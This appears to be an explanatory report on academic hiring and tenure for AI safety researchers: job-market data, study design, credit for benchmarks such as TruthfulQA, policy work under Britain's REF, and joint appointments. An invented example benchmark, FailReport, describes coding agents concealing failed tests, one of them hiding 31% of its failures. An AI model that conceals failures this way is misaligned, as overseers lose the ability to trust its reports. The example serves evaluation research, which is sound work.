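Data on a complete group of people would be much more informative than a list of successes, because it would include those who did something else. Training programmes are one possible source, but their published results usually don't measure how participants fare on the faculty job market. MATS, for example, reports that most of its earlier participants went on to work on AI safety, which counts a job at a company the same as a professorship. Most of its participants are also early in their careers and were never candidates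 for faculty posts.

Fellowships for doctoral students would be a better source. Open Philanthropy began one for AI researchers in 2018 and published the names of each class, so anyone could look up where all the fellows went. But each class was small. If two of seven fellows became professors, the true rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%. The fellows had also won a competition that a hiring committee would notice, so they would probably do better than most safety students.

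The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences several times since 2016, and in the more recent surveys most of them said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. This makes it unlikely that most AI professors object to the whole subject. But someone can want more safety research and still think a particular candidate's papers are weak, or prefer to hire a database researcher for the department's only post. Many of the respondents also work at companies or are still students, and many of the professors who vote on hiring don't work on AI.

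One strong supporter or opponent on a search committee can decide whether a safety candidate gets an interview, so the attitudes of a few people matter more than the average attitude. A survey average can't show how often this happens.

### Competition from AI companies

Among 2025 computing PhD graduates whose jobs were known, 61.7% of those from US universities went to industry and 32.2% to academia, according to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*. The academic group includes postdocs and teaching staff as well as tenure-track professors. Departments did not know what had happened to 578 of the 2,093 graduates, so academia's true share could be anywhere from 23% to 51%.

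People who want to be professors face less competition because many of the strongest graduates never apply. Safety researchers may benefit more than most, since AI companies hire so many people in their field, often including those who would have competed with them for faculty jobs. A department that wants someone in interpretability might have only a few good applicants even if dozens of people have recently finished doctorates in it.

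The benefit varies from year to year. Among departments that reported consistently, the share of new PhDs entering academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025, but the number of computer science doctorates rose by 16.1%. If both changes applied to the same graduates, the number entering academia fell by only about 4%. The number of assistant professors in CRA's own group of departments fell by 6.6%.

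Company salaries also raise the cost of staying in academia. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes fears that high pay is drawing AI researchers away from universities. Someone who could earn $200,000 a year more at a company gives up $1.2 million over six years as an assistant professor, with no guarantee of tenure at the end. Even a safety researcher who cares little about money may find the faculty job harder to justify if they think the company job would do more to prevent harm.

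Departments know this, and some may hesitate to make an offer they expect the candidate to refuse. Nearly half of the explanations for unfilled posts were about refused offers, although CRA did not ask whether those candidates went to companies or other universities. A safety candidate who has worked at an AI company should probably explain, without waiting to be asked, why they want to be a professor. Good reasons might be the freedom to publish, the chance to train students, or research questions that no company wants to fund.

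Some universities are responding with large hiring programmes. Fortune reports that Johns Hopkins plans to spend $2 billion over five years on an institute for data science and AI, with more than 100 new tenure-track faculty and 750 PhD students. Companies also fund some university research, such as a collaboration between Google and the University of Chicago on trustworthy AI. Such money could help a safety professor stay in academia, but someone who studies the failures of commercial models has reason to be careful about depending on the companies that make them.

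Fewer professors leave for companies than talk of a brain drain suggests. Of the 267 departures that the Computing Research Association counted in 2025, only 20 (7.5%) were to jobs outside academia, and those came from 14 departments. These figures combine all ranks and all areas of computing, so the rate among young AI professors could be much higher. They also leave out people who never took a faculty post, and they may miss professors who spend a long leave at a company while still employed by their university.

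Some people move from industry to faculty jobs, so a few years at a company don't rule out an academic post. If the three sources given earlier account for 89% of new assistant professors, the remaining 11%, or about 25 people, seem to have come from industry. The true figure may be lower, because CRA's commentary says that people hired from industry mostly took posts off the tenure track.

### A study that would settle the question

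The simplest useful study would follow everyone who finished a machine learning PhD at a large group of universities over several years. Researchers would first decide which dissertations were about safety, using both a broad and a narrow definition, without knowing what jobs the graduates got. They would then need to ask each graduate whether they had applied for tenure-track posts, because a safety researcher who went straight to a company without applying has not failed on the academic market.

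To measure how safety-focused candidates fare, researchers would match each one with applicants from the same department who finished at about the same time and had similar supervisors. They would mainly compare the share of each group with a tenure-track post three years later. Recording how many interviews and offers each person got would also help, because it would distinguish someone who turns down two offers from someone who gets none.

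It is harder to decide whether to match people on publications. If safety papers are harder to publish at good conferences, comparing people with equal publication records would hide part of the disadvantage of choosing safety. But if safety attracts stronger students, ignoring publications would make the topic look better for job prospects than it is. The researchers could match people on their record before they chose a topic, such as papers from the first year of the PhD, and then report a second comparison that also included later papers. The first comparison would be more useful to a student choosing a topic, while the second would be better evidence of whether committees treat equal records equally.

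The number of people required depends on how big the difference is. With equal groups, the usual formula for the size of each is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' chances of getting a post. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The table assumes that 20% of the comparison group succeed, as in the earlier example of a student choosing a topic.

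| Safety candidates' chance of a post | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 73 |
| 10% | 197 |
| 15% | 903 |
| 17% | 2,626 |

A fairly small study could therefore test the 5% break-even point from that example, which applies to a student who would never switch to safety after tenure. Testing the 17% point, for a student certain to switch, would require 2,626 safety candidates, and there are surely not that many.

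Non-safety candidates are much easier to find, so the researchers could match each safety candidate with four of them. They could then detect a fall from 20% to 10% with about 100 safety candidates and 400 others. If people replied at the same rate as departments did to the Taulbee Survey, the researchers would need to contact about 165 safety candidates. That is probably feasible for safety in the broad sense, but for the narrow sense they might have to combine many years of graduates, during which the market could change considerably.

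Comparing tenure rates would take far more people. To tell an 80% tenure rate from a 60% one, the study would need about 79 new professors in each group. If one candidate in five gets a post, it would have to start with nearly 400 safety candidates and then wait six or seven years for the tenure decisions.

A quicker approach would be an experiment in which researchers sent professors made-up applications that were identical except for the research topic, and asked whom they would interview. Psychologists and economists have tested for gender bias in this way. Way and colleagues point out that one such experiment left out publications and reference letters, so it was unclear whether the answers reflected real preferences. A safety version would have to include both, and the papers would have to seem equally good to someone who knew neither topic. It would show whether professors mark down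 safety at the first stage of a search, but not what happens when a real department has to agree on one person to hire.

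## Getting tenure credit for benchmarks, software and model evaluations

AI safety researchers make many things besides papers. To test whether a model would help with a cyberattack, researchers have to write tasks, build an environment to run them in and decide how to score the results. Other researchers may find the resulting benchmark more useful than the paper describing it. Some projects produce software, such as a tool for monitoring AI agents. Others produce model evaluations, which test what a particular AI system can do or tends to do and may appear only in a company's report.

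Benchmarks, software and model evaluations can enter a tenure dossier through a published paper, as a separate research product, in the external letters, or as service. Research counts for more than service, so it matters a great deal how a department classifies the work. Nobody appears to have measured how building benchmarks or tools instead of writing papers affects a safety researcher's chance of tenure, so the best available evidence is what departments' written rules allow.

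### The 1999 memo

Computer scientists were asking for credit for what they build long before AI safety was a field. In a 1999 Computing Research Association memo best known for defending conference papers, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman also argued that software, chips and robots, which they called artefacts, are scholarship. Unlike a chemist's equipment, which only helps to measure something, a computer scientist's artefact also embodies the idea under test. Other researchers can run it and learn things that would not fit into a paper.

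The three thought that computer scientists should get credit for a new creation only if they show that it is better. They borrowed this argument from Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, who reasoned that a newly discovered fact about nature is a contribution however small it is, whereas anyone can create something new. A safety benchmark might be better because it catches a behaviour that earlier tests missed or is harder for models to game.

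A committee therefore has to establish whether the benefits came from the candidate's own idea, and how large and important they were. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman recommended letters from people who knew the artefact well, including users, competitors, collaborators and colleagues in industry. They accepted that some of these writers would be biased and left it to the committee to allow for that. Under today's arm's-length rules, the ideal letter writer is a heavy user who has never worked with the candidate.

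The memo cautioned against relying on popularity, because software companies constantly release widely used programs that contain no new ideas, and people download software they never run. Amato and colleagues repeated this warning in 2025. They suggest considering downloads, user numbers, patents and licences, but leaving the judgement of quality to academic experts. They also point out that citing software and datasets is not yet standard practice, so a tool that many people rely on may have few citations.

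### What departments' rules say

Florida State University's computer science department attached the memo to the background material for reviewers of its tenure files, and the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* quotes it to support separate criteria for computer science.

American University's *Tenure and Promotion Guidelines* (2023) name artefacts as a criterion for scholarship and require candidates to show that theirs are better than what existed before. The guidelines also list technical reports and preprints, and accept citations as evidence of their impact, so an evaluation report that was never peer reviewed could still earn some credit.

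Ohio State University (2025) lists "substantial work products other than traditional publications (such as software)" as evidence for a candidate's publication record. It also treats adoption by others as evidence of a work's significance, so a benchmark can help a candidate both as a work product and through its use by other people. The department can ask for external letters in the fourth year if a candidate works in an emerging field. These letters would give a safety researcher's colleagues an early idea of whether outsiders regard the benchmark as serious research.

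Boston University is more cautious. It may count major software and databases as research contributions, particularly if external evaluators say they are and the candidate released them as part of papers at leading conferences or in leading journals. A benchmark with a NeurIPS paper would do well under this rule, while a popular tool with no paper would depend heavily on the evaluators' letters. The University of South Florida also lists software and databases as research products in its *Guidelines for Tenure and Promotion*, but it expects candidates to be a principal author on a substantial number of publications.

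Departments can disagree about less common artefacts, such as games. American University includes games in its list. The University of Colorado Colorado Springs recognises peer-reviewed video games as creative work but gives no credit for them towards tenure or promotion, so it restricts them to faculty who already have tenure. An assistant professor there who built a game to test whether AI agents cheat would probably need to publish a research paper about the results to get credit.

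Generous rules may not help if the committee applying them doesn't understand the work. A journal article quoted in infoDOCKET's *Ten Simple Rules For Recognizing Data and Software Contributions* (2024) argues that the result depends as much on committee members' knowledge of data and software as on the guidelines. A candidate whose committee has never used a benchmark should explain why a good one is hard to make.

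### The NeurIPS track for benchmarks

The easiest way to get credit for a benchmark is to publish a peer-reviewed paper about it, but this used to be difficult at NeurIPS. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that the conference had been accepting fewer than five papers a year focused on new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They partly blamed reviewing rules designed for papers about algorithms. For example, reviewers often could not assess a dataset without learning who had made it, and the rules did not ask them to check how researchers had collected the data or whether it would stay available.

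The new track had its own criteria and let reviewers see the authors' names. Vanschoren and Yeung reported that it accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36%) in its first year. Those papers appeared in separate proceedings, but the track's papers have been in the main NeurIPS proceedings since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page. A committee that counts a candidate's NeurIPS papers will now count these benchmark papers too, although rankings that divide credit among authors still give each author less for a paper with many authors.

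Publication in the track doesn't guarantee respect. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track*, by Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren, who organised the track in its second year, described work on datasets and benchmarks as "often still undervalued". The track has since become much larger, with 1,995 submissions in 2025, but some reviewers don't inspect the data. In a NeurIPS survey that year, 11% of the reviewers who replied said they had relied on the papers without inspecting the datasets directly. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, so the true share could be quite different. A committee can take acceptance as a sign that experts approved of the paper, but not that anybody checked the individual questions.

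In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track and widened its scope. It now invites audits of existing benchmarks, red-teaming studies, negative results and research on saturation, where models score so highly that a benchmark no longer separates them. Authors don't have to introduce a new model or beat an earlier result. This suits safety researchers who study whether a test can be trusted, including those who criticise other people's benchmarks.

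### TruthfulQA from release to use

Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether language models repeat common falsehoods. It has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people.

| Date | What happened | What it would add to a dossier |
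|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | The authors post the paper | Proof of authorship and date |
| March 2022 | OpenAI reports InstructGPT's results on it | Use by a developer, though not an independent one |
| May 2022 | The ACL conference publishes the paper | Peer review at a leading venue |
| March 2023 | OpenAI includes it in the GPT-4 technical report | Continued use in a major release |
| July 2023 | Meta uses it to measure the truthfulness of Llama 2 | Use by a company with no author on the paper |
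| June 2024 | Hugging Face drops it from its public ranking of open models | A sign that it had become less useful |
| January 2025 | Turner and Kurzeja publish a serious flaw, and the authors release a new multiple-choice version | A fault and a quick response |

The paper had well over a thousand citations by the end of 2024. Downloads are harder to interpret. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such datasets, displays a dataset's downloads over the past month rather than a running total, so a candidate would have to record them regularly. Evaluation software also fetches datasets automatically, so one laboratory running many tests can look like many users.

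InstructGPT's use of the benchmark is weaker evidence of adoption than it seems, because Hilton worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Meta's use is better evidence that outsiders valued the benchmark. A candidate with a benchmark like this could have made an excellent case for it in a 2023 tenure review, but the case would have been more complicated two years later.

### Popularity and merit

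Wide use of a benchmark may only show that it is fashionable. Researchers often choose a test because earlier papers used it and they want comparable results. Vanschoren and Yeung noted that good scores on a few established datasets help authors get papers accepted, which encourages researchers to keep using them. Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster found in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, which AIhub covered in *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), that researchers within a given area were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets, and that a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the most used ones. A benchmark may also be popular because it is the only one on its topic, since a company that wants to report something about honesty, for example, will use whatever test exists.

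Committees can look for better evidence in expert letters and validity studies, which test whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules could score 79.6% on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without using the questions, because the wrong answers had recognisable patterns. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Scores on several benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, mostly reflected general ability, so a better score on one of these is weak evidence that anyone has made a model safer.

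Letters can add what these studies leave out, such as whether an expert would still use the benchmark if there were a good alternative. But the experts may follow the same fashions as everyone else, so a validity study by outsiders is usually more convincing. Such studies take time. These two came about three years after TruthfulQA, and a benchmark released in the fourth year of the tenure track may not have one by the time of the review. The candidate can do some of this testing before release, for example by hiding the questions and checking whether models still score well.

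### Work that is hard to verify

Some evaluations are confidential. A researcher might test an unreleased model for a company, or for a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, under an agreement not to describe the results. The NeurIPS track is little help in such cases, because it requires authors to make new datasets public by the time they submit the final paper (NeurIPS, 2026). They can keep part of a test set private, but the public part has to be the main contribution. They can restrict access only when the public good requires it, as with sensitive medical data, and a large section of the public has to be able to apply for access. A test containing instructions for making a biological weapon would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

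When a candidate's model evaluation is confidential, the committee can get written confirmation of who commissioned the work, when it took place and what the candidate did, but it cannot judge the quality of a test it isn't allowed to read. Someone who has read the test can write a letter about it, but the committee has to trust the writer. American University counts selection as an outside expert for research-related projects as scholarship, and considers the quality of the organisation and the scope of the task. Ohio State lists consulting under service. Before starting, a researcher would be wise to agree with whoever commissioned the work on what they may publish, perhaps the method with harmless tasks in place of the real ones.

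Contributions to system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, risks and tests, are only partly public. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 thanked outside testers by name and added that taking part did not imply endorsement of the company's plans. An acknowledgement proves that someone took part, but not whether they spent a day or six months on the work. The candidate should identify the exact passage that reports their test and ask the developer to confirm who designed it. If the card doesn't name the testers, the committee can only connect the result with the candidate through the developer's confirmation.

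Some benchmarks and evaluation reports have dozens of authors or more. Close to a thousand people contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very difficult academic questions whose organisers offered co-authorship to people who wrote accepted questions. The person who designed the project and someone who wrote a single question can both list the paper on their CVs. Boston University gives credit in proportion to each person's contribution, and Ohio State adjusts paper counts for multiple authorship, but their committees still need to find out who did what. Author order is an unreliable guide because conventions differ between fields. Amato and colleagues note that theorists list authors alphabetically, while some other fields put the senior author last. The best evidence is a contribution statement published with the paper. A public code repository can also show who wrote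 which files, though not who had the idea.

Tools can become obsolete within a year, when models change or a company changes how outside software connects to them. A repository that dozens of people used in the candidate's second year may look abandoned when the candidate comes up for tenure. The committee can check archived versions, release dates, and papers that used the tool while it worked. It can also ask whether later tools copied the design, since the 1999 memo lists providing the foundation for another artefact as a form of impact. Amato and colleagues treat managing code and data repositories as valuable service. An assistant professor should be careful about promising years of maintenance, which takes time away from research and may earn credit only as service, the category that matters least.

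A faulty benchmark can still be a good contribution, depending on the fault. The committee can check who found the problem, how quickly the authors corrected it and whether the paper's conclusions still hold. A few errors in the answer key may not change how models rank. A fault that lets a model score well without reading the questions is much worse, because the benchmark may not have measured what its authors claimed. The dossier should describe any known fault in the benchmark, since the external reviewers have probably already heard about it.

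### One dossier entry, written twice

Suppose a candidate comes up for tenure in autumn 2026 with a benchmark called FailReport, which tests whether AI coding agents admit that their code has failed a test. The benchmark and all the details below are invented. The CV has only this:

> "FailReport: Do Coding Agents Disclose Failed Tests?" (with 24 co-authors). NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track, 2024.

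A chemist on the college committee would learn that the candidate was one of 25 authors of a conference paper. The candidate could write a fuller entry for the research statement:

> FailReport contains 320 programming tasks. Earlier tests used a second AI model to judge whether an agent's report was honest, whereas FailReport compares the report with a log the agent cannot edit. According to the paper's contribution statement, the candidate proposed the project, designed this scoring method and wrote 90 of the tasks. Two of the candidate's doctoral students built the test environment. On 1 September 2026 the paper had 140 citations on Google Scholar, 118 of them from papers that share no author with it. Eleven outside groups had published results on the benchmark, and two AI companies had reported scores in system cards, in March and August 2025. In June 2025 one of these companies postponed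 a feature that would have let its agent change live software without human approval, after the agent concealed 31% of its failed tests. The engineer who led the company's review has never worked with the candidate and can confirm the reason for the delay. An outside audit in January 2026 found that the benchmark had wrong answers for 14 tasks. The team corrected them that month, and the ranking of the 12 models in the paper did not change.

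The postponed feature is the most impressive part of the entry, because a company can report a score without acting on it. It is also the easiest part to exaggerate, because the company might have postponed the feature anyway. The engineer should therefore explain what else was wrong with the feature and how much the benchmark result mattered. If the company won't let the engineer write, the candidate should leave out the delay and rely on the system cards.

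The candidate should give the engineer's name to the department chair and let the department request the letter. At a university that wants letters only from academics, the chair could ask whether the file may include the engineer's confirmation separately. The academic reviewers would assess whether the scoring method was new, which the engineer may not be able to judge.

Those reviewers should also get the benchmark itself. Amato and colleagues recommend sending letter writers representative artefacts and the data needed to reproduce the results, and Ohio State allows artefacts in the portfolio it sends out. For FailReport, the candidate could include ten sample tasks, two agents' reports and the logs of what really happened. A reviewer could read these in an hour and decide whether the scoring was fair.

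## Getting tenure credit for policy and public work

Many AI safety researchers also do work for people outside universities. Legislators ask them to testify, standards bodies ask for help with technical rules, and governments recruit them for a year or two to test AI models. Some write expert reports or newspaper articles. A North American tenure committee will usually treat all this as service unless the candidate shows that it produced new research. British universities have a financial reason to value it more, because part of their government funding depends on their research's effects outside academia.

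### What North American rules reward

Several of the researchers who studied journal impact factors in tenure rules also studied how those rules treat public work. For *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019) collected 864 review, promotion and tenure documents from 129 universities in the US and Canada, including rules from 381 departments and other units. They chose the universities mostly at random within each type of institution, searched the documents for a list of terms, and manually checked the passages about public engagement.

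About 64% of the institutions mentioned public or community engagement in research at least once. But the word "service" appeared within 15 words of "public" 1,170 times, and "research" did so 668 times. Only 9% of research universities mentioned the public impact of academic work, while 75% mentioned citations or similar measures. At least 90% of each type of institution listed traditional outputs such as journal articles, books and grants.

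These mentions don't show how anyone voted. Alperin and colleagues collected the documents in 2016 and 2017 and did not report computer science separately. Only 18% of the units were in the physical sciences and mathematics.

The individual rules they quote are more useful to a candidate than the averages. The psychology department at the University of Guelph normally counts magazine articles as service to the community. Kalamazoo College accepts public work as scholarship only if it comes directly from the academic's expertise and produces "new ways of thinking". At the University of Southern Mississippi, the geography and geology department can count a report to a funding agency as applied research if it has been rigorously reviewed and takes a new approach to a problem.

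Whether policy work counts as service matters a great deal in a tenure vote. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's physical sciences division, significant professional service can strengthen a tenure case but cannot be the basis for it. The University of Utah's economists treat service as secondary but still expect an adequate amount. Testimony that counts as service might therefore help a candidate whose research is already good enough, but it is very unlikely to make up for research that falls short. Illinois is an exception because it allows tenure based mainly on public engagement, though it still requires sufficiently strong research.

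Departments rarely publish exactly how much weight they give to research, teaching and service. According to *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, most academics assume that excellent teaching and service cannot make up for a weak publication record. In focus groups for *Public engagement*, one academic without tenure called public engagement "icing on the cake", and another knew how a publication counted toward tenure but not how public engagement did.

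The table gives rough judgements, based on these rules, of how a typical department would class five kinds of work.

| Work | Usual class | What could make it research |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | Service | A published paper containing the analysis behind it |
| Standards work | Service | A new test or measurement method that the candidate also publishes |
| Secondment to a government institute | Service, or time away from the university | Papers that the institute allows the candidate to publish |
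| Expert report | Service or research | New findings and independent review |
| Newspaper article or blog post | Service or nothing | Very little, unless it leads to a paper |

Departments disagree most about expert advice. It can count as scholarship at American University but is service at Ohio State, so a candidate should find out which rule applies before agreeing to spend months on a report. Illinois's sample division of time sets aside 20% for service, which is only one day a week, and committees and paper reviews take up part of that.

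### How Britain scores impact

Expert panels periodically grade the research of British universities in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The government's funding bodies use the grades to help divide about £2 billion a year. REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) gives 55% of the score to research outputs, 25% to engagement and impact, and 20% to strategy, people and the research environment. Impact also made up 25% of the score in the last REF, in 2021. Universities must submit their evidence by 24 November 2028, and the results will come out in December 2029.

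Departments show their impact through short case studies. Under the REF 2029 (2025) rules, a department with the equivalent of 30 full-time staff submits three. Each is worth a third of the 25% for impact, or about 8% of the department's overall result, so a colleague whose research changed a law can be very valuable to the department.

The case study has to show that the research made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. If an academic gave expert testimony, the department must show that the advice, or the invitation to give it, drew on the department's own research. If the panel isn't convinced, it leaves the case study unclassified. Engagement gets no separate score (University of Portsmouth staff guidance, *Engagement in the Research Excellence Framework*, 2026), so even frequent testimony earns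 nothing if nobody acts on it.

For REF 2021, the research behind a case study had to be worth at least two stars on a four-star scale, but for REF 2029 it only has to meet the definition of research. This could help a safety researcher whose most influential work was a practical report that other academics did not find very original.

REF grades departments, not individuals, so it doesn't decide promotions. A head of department who needs a case study has a reason to support the person who can provide one, but the promotion committee may still care more about papers. Only the university where an academic did the research can use it in a case study, so a lecturer with great influence on policy may be worth more to their current university than to another.

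Expert reports can also be submitted as research outputs, which make up the 55%. The 2029 list includes policy summaries, policy analyses and research syntheses, according to *Cultivating conformity or promoting pluralism?* (2026). Few departments have done this so far. Politics departments submitted 4,146 outputs in 2021, of which only 20 were non-traditional, according to the British International Studies Association's summary of work by Helena Farrand Carrapico and Stefan Wolff. Across all fields, such outputs scored about as well as others, but universities had presumably picked their best ones, so an ordinary policy report might do worse.

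### What an AI safety case had to prove

REF 2021's *Impact case study database* contains eight case studies from Oxford's philosophers, including one on AI safety, *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*. In it, Oxford claimed that research at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed, had changed public understanding, government policy, the practices of companies and other institutions, and philanthropic funding. It gave particular credit to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

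As evidence of the book's effect on public understanding, Oxford reported that it had sold more than 250,000 copies and reached over seven million people. The second figure seems to be the total views of Bostrom's TED talk (4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube). Some people probably watched it twice, and most viewers may not have changed their minds. Oxford therefore added quotations from readers, including one who wanted to change fields to work on controlling AI.

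The claims about government policy mostly concern recommendations. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt testified to a House of Commons committee, which later recommended a standing commission on AI. In 2017 Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee. It recommended more funding for PhD places in AI, which is not obviously a safety measure, and recommended that grant applicants show awareness of how others might misuse their research. Ministers can reject such recommendations. Committees also hear from many witnesses, so a recommendation that follows someone's testimony is weak evidence that the testimony caused it.

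Oxford's claim about OpenAI is even harder to assess. OpenAI led a 2020 report on how AI developers could prove their claims about safety and promised to adopt several of its recommendations. Oxford said Miles Brundage led its researchers' contribution, but according to the case study's staff list, he left Oxford in August 2018. It isn't clear how much of OpenAI's promise was due to Oxford and how much to OpenAI's staff.

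The evidence on philanthropy is better because the people who made the decisions explained their reasons. Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million since 2015 to projects on risks from advanced AI. Its chief executive had publicly said *Superintelligence* was one reason he came to take those risks seriously, and a programme officer wrote to confirm that Bostrom's work had influenced the organisation's decisions.

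Another of the Oxford philosophers' case studies, on assisted dying, has a clearer link to government action. The 2016 report of a parliamentary inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria cited Julian Savulescu's research heavily. The state legalised assisted dying in 2017, and more than 220 people had died under the law by the end of 2020. Victoria might well have passed the law without Savulescu, but a reader can follow his research from an article to a parliamentary report and then to a law.

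REF does not publish a score for each case study, so outsiders can't look up how the panel rated the AI one. The AI case study gives more evidence of decisions based on the research than the summary of *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an earlier case study about Bostrom's work, which relied on advisory roles, public lectures and media interviews. An invitation shows that somebody wanted an expert's opinion, but not that they acted on it. American candidates could make the same distinction when they describe policy work in a dossier.

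### Secondments to government institutes

On a secondment, an academic works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns. Oxford has two prominent examples of academics who joined the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Christ Church's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* announced that Gal, who teaches computer science at the college, would be the first research director of the taskforce that preceded the institute. Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, later joined him as a research director.

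Oxford has recognised these roles publicly. Christopher Summerfield's University of Oxford staff profile lists his government post next to his professorship and a major research award. That is good publicity for him and the university, but it doesn't show that a promotion committee gave him credit for the post. When Summerfield joined the institute, he was already a full professor and Gal was already an associate professor, so their careers are weak evidence of how a new lecturer would fare.

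An advertisement for another post at the AI Safety Institute offered a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months, full-time or part-time. A full-time secondment of that length would take up between a sixth and a third of an American assistant professor's six-year tenure track. Two years at half-time would take as much research time as one year at full-time. The candidate should get written answers about whether the time counts towards the six years, who will supervise their doctoral students, and what the institute will let them publish.

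A long secondment can leave a gap in the publication record even if the work was excellent, particularly if much of it was confidential testing. A British university may also be unable to submit the work to the REF, which requires the academic to have done the research while working as a member of its staff. A part-time arrangement that leaves time for publishable research is probably safer for somebody without a permanent post.

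### Should policy work count as research?

Advising a government can take as much expert judgement as writing a paper. An official deciding whether to require tests before companies release a model needs someone who understands how those tests fail, and the decision may affect far more people than a paper would. Citations don't measure this influence because, as Alperin and colleagues point out, they reflect only how other scholars use the work. If universities give no credit for advising, junior academics have a good reason to leave it to company employees, who get paid for it. Alperin and colleagues also note that women spend more time on service, often to the detriment of their careers.

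Advice can be useful without containing anything new. For example, a professor can greatly help a minister by explaining other people's research. Under Kalamazoo's sensible rule, the test is whether the work produced new ideas. A university that values other public work can reward it with less teaching or higher pay without calling it research. Separating research from public work is much harder for scholars of AI governance, because policy is the subject of their research.

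Advocacy is also difficult to review. If a candidate writes a report arguing that governments should license AI developers, reviewers may be too generous or too harsh depending on whether they favour licensing. A REF 2021 case study from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with improvements in AI governance around the world. A committee would want to know how much of that activity was research and how much lobbying.

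A department can reduce this problem by asking reviewers to judge the report's evidence separately from its recommendation, and by choosing at least one reviewer who disagrees with the recommendation. Arguing for a policy doesn't disqualify a report as scholarship, since economists and lawyers often do this in journals. But if the report ignores the main evidence against licensing, the committee should count it as advocacy, even if the government adopts the proposal.

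Influence on policy is hard to attribute even when a report is good scholarship. Many people usually push for the same change, and the officials who write testimonials may be generous to someone who helped them. Attribution is even harder in AI safety because, although REF counts preventing harm as impact, nobody can prove who prevented an accident that did not happen.

Candidates can get around some of this by making smaller claims. An official could confirm that a regulator adopted a particular test, say where the idea came from and name anyone else who had suggested it. Committees already make similar judgements about papers with dozens of authors. They should be cautious about rewarding adoption itself, because ministers sometimes reject careful proposals and accept weak ones. It would be fairer to judge the analysis as research and use its adoption only as evidence that the work mattered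 outside the university.

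## Joint appointments and reviews for governance and sociotechnical scholars

Scholars of AI governance often need two disciplines for one project. For example, studying who should pay when an AI agent causes damage requires an understanding of both liability law and how the agent works. The same is true of sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions that build, use or are affected by them. Universities sometimes give these scholars a joint appointment, a post shared by two or more departments or other units.

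Each unit in a joint appointment has its own idea of a good publication record. Computer scientists want papers, usually coauthored, at selective conferences. Philosophers tend to give more credit to single-authored journal articles, and in much of political science the main achievement is a book. American law schools want long articles in law reviews, most of which are student-edited and not peer-reviewed. A computer science department that counts only peer-reviewed work might give no credit for a law review article that took the candidate a year.

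### One record under two sets of rules

Suppose a candidate with a joint appointment in computer science and law has published five co-authored conference papers, two solo law review articles, and one article in a peer-reviewed policy journal in five years. The computer science department gives one point for each peer-reviewed paper and expects ten. The law school gives one point for each law review article and half a point for other journal articles, and expects four. These rules are invented to illustrate how the problem arises, and real departments also read the work.

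| Work | Computer science | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Five conference papers | 5 | 0 |
| Two law review articles | 0 | 2 |
| One policy journal article | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 2.5 |
| Expected for tenure | 10 | 4 |

The candidate has 60% of what the computer scientists expect for tenure and about 63% of what the lawyers expect, so both departments would vote no. But the conference papers alone make up half of a computer science tenure case, and the law review articles make up half of a law case. With the policy article included, the candidate has done at least 10% more work than either department asks of its own specialists.

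Citation counts can make the record look worse. If one of the law articles has 15 citations and similar law articles average 10, its field-normalised score is 1.5. A computer scientist who compares it with machine learning papers that average 40 would get a score below 0.4 and might conclude that nobody reads the candidate's work. Conversely, a conference paper that is below average for machine learning could look exceptional when compared with law articles.

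The external letters are harder to fix. If the university gets three letters from computer scientists and three from lawyers, only three people can judge any one paper with confidence, about half the usual number. If a computer scientist writes "I cannot assess the legal argument," the committee may also mistake this for lukewarm support. Possibly none of the six can judge how well the candidate has combined the two fields, though that combination may be the most original part of the work.

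Even two referees who both work on AI can value different things in research. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compares three areas of AI that deal with effects on people. According to the paper, AI safety researchers value a system that can learn what humans want, researchers in fair machine learning value guarantees about how a system treats different people, and those who work on robots and other machines that operate around people value precise control. The paper describes these as tastes that could change, and AI safety research has broadened considerably since 2021. Still, a department that asks a fairness specialist to assess a safety researcher, or the reverse, may get a letter about what the candidate should have studied rather than about the work they did.

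### Output and citations

Several large studies have examined whether working across disciplines harms academic careers. None of them covers AI governance separately, so their figures are a rough guide at best.

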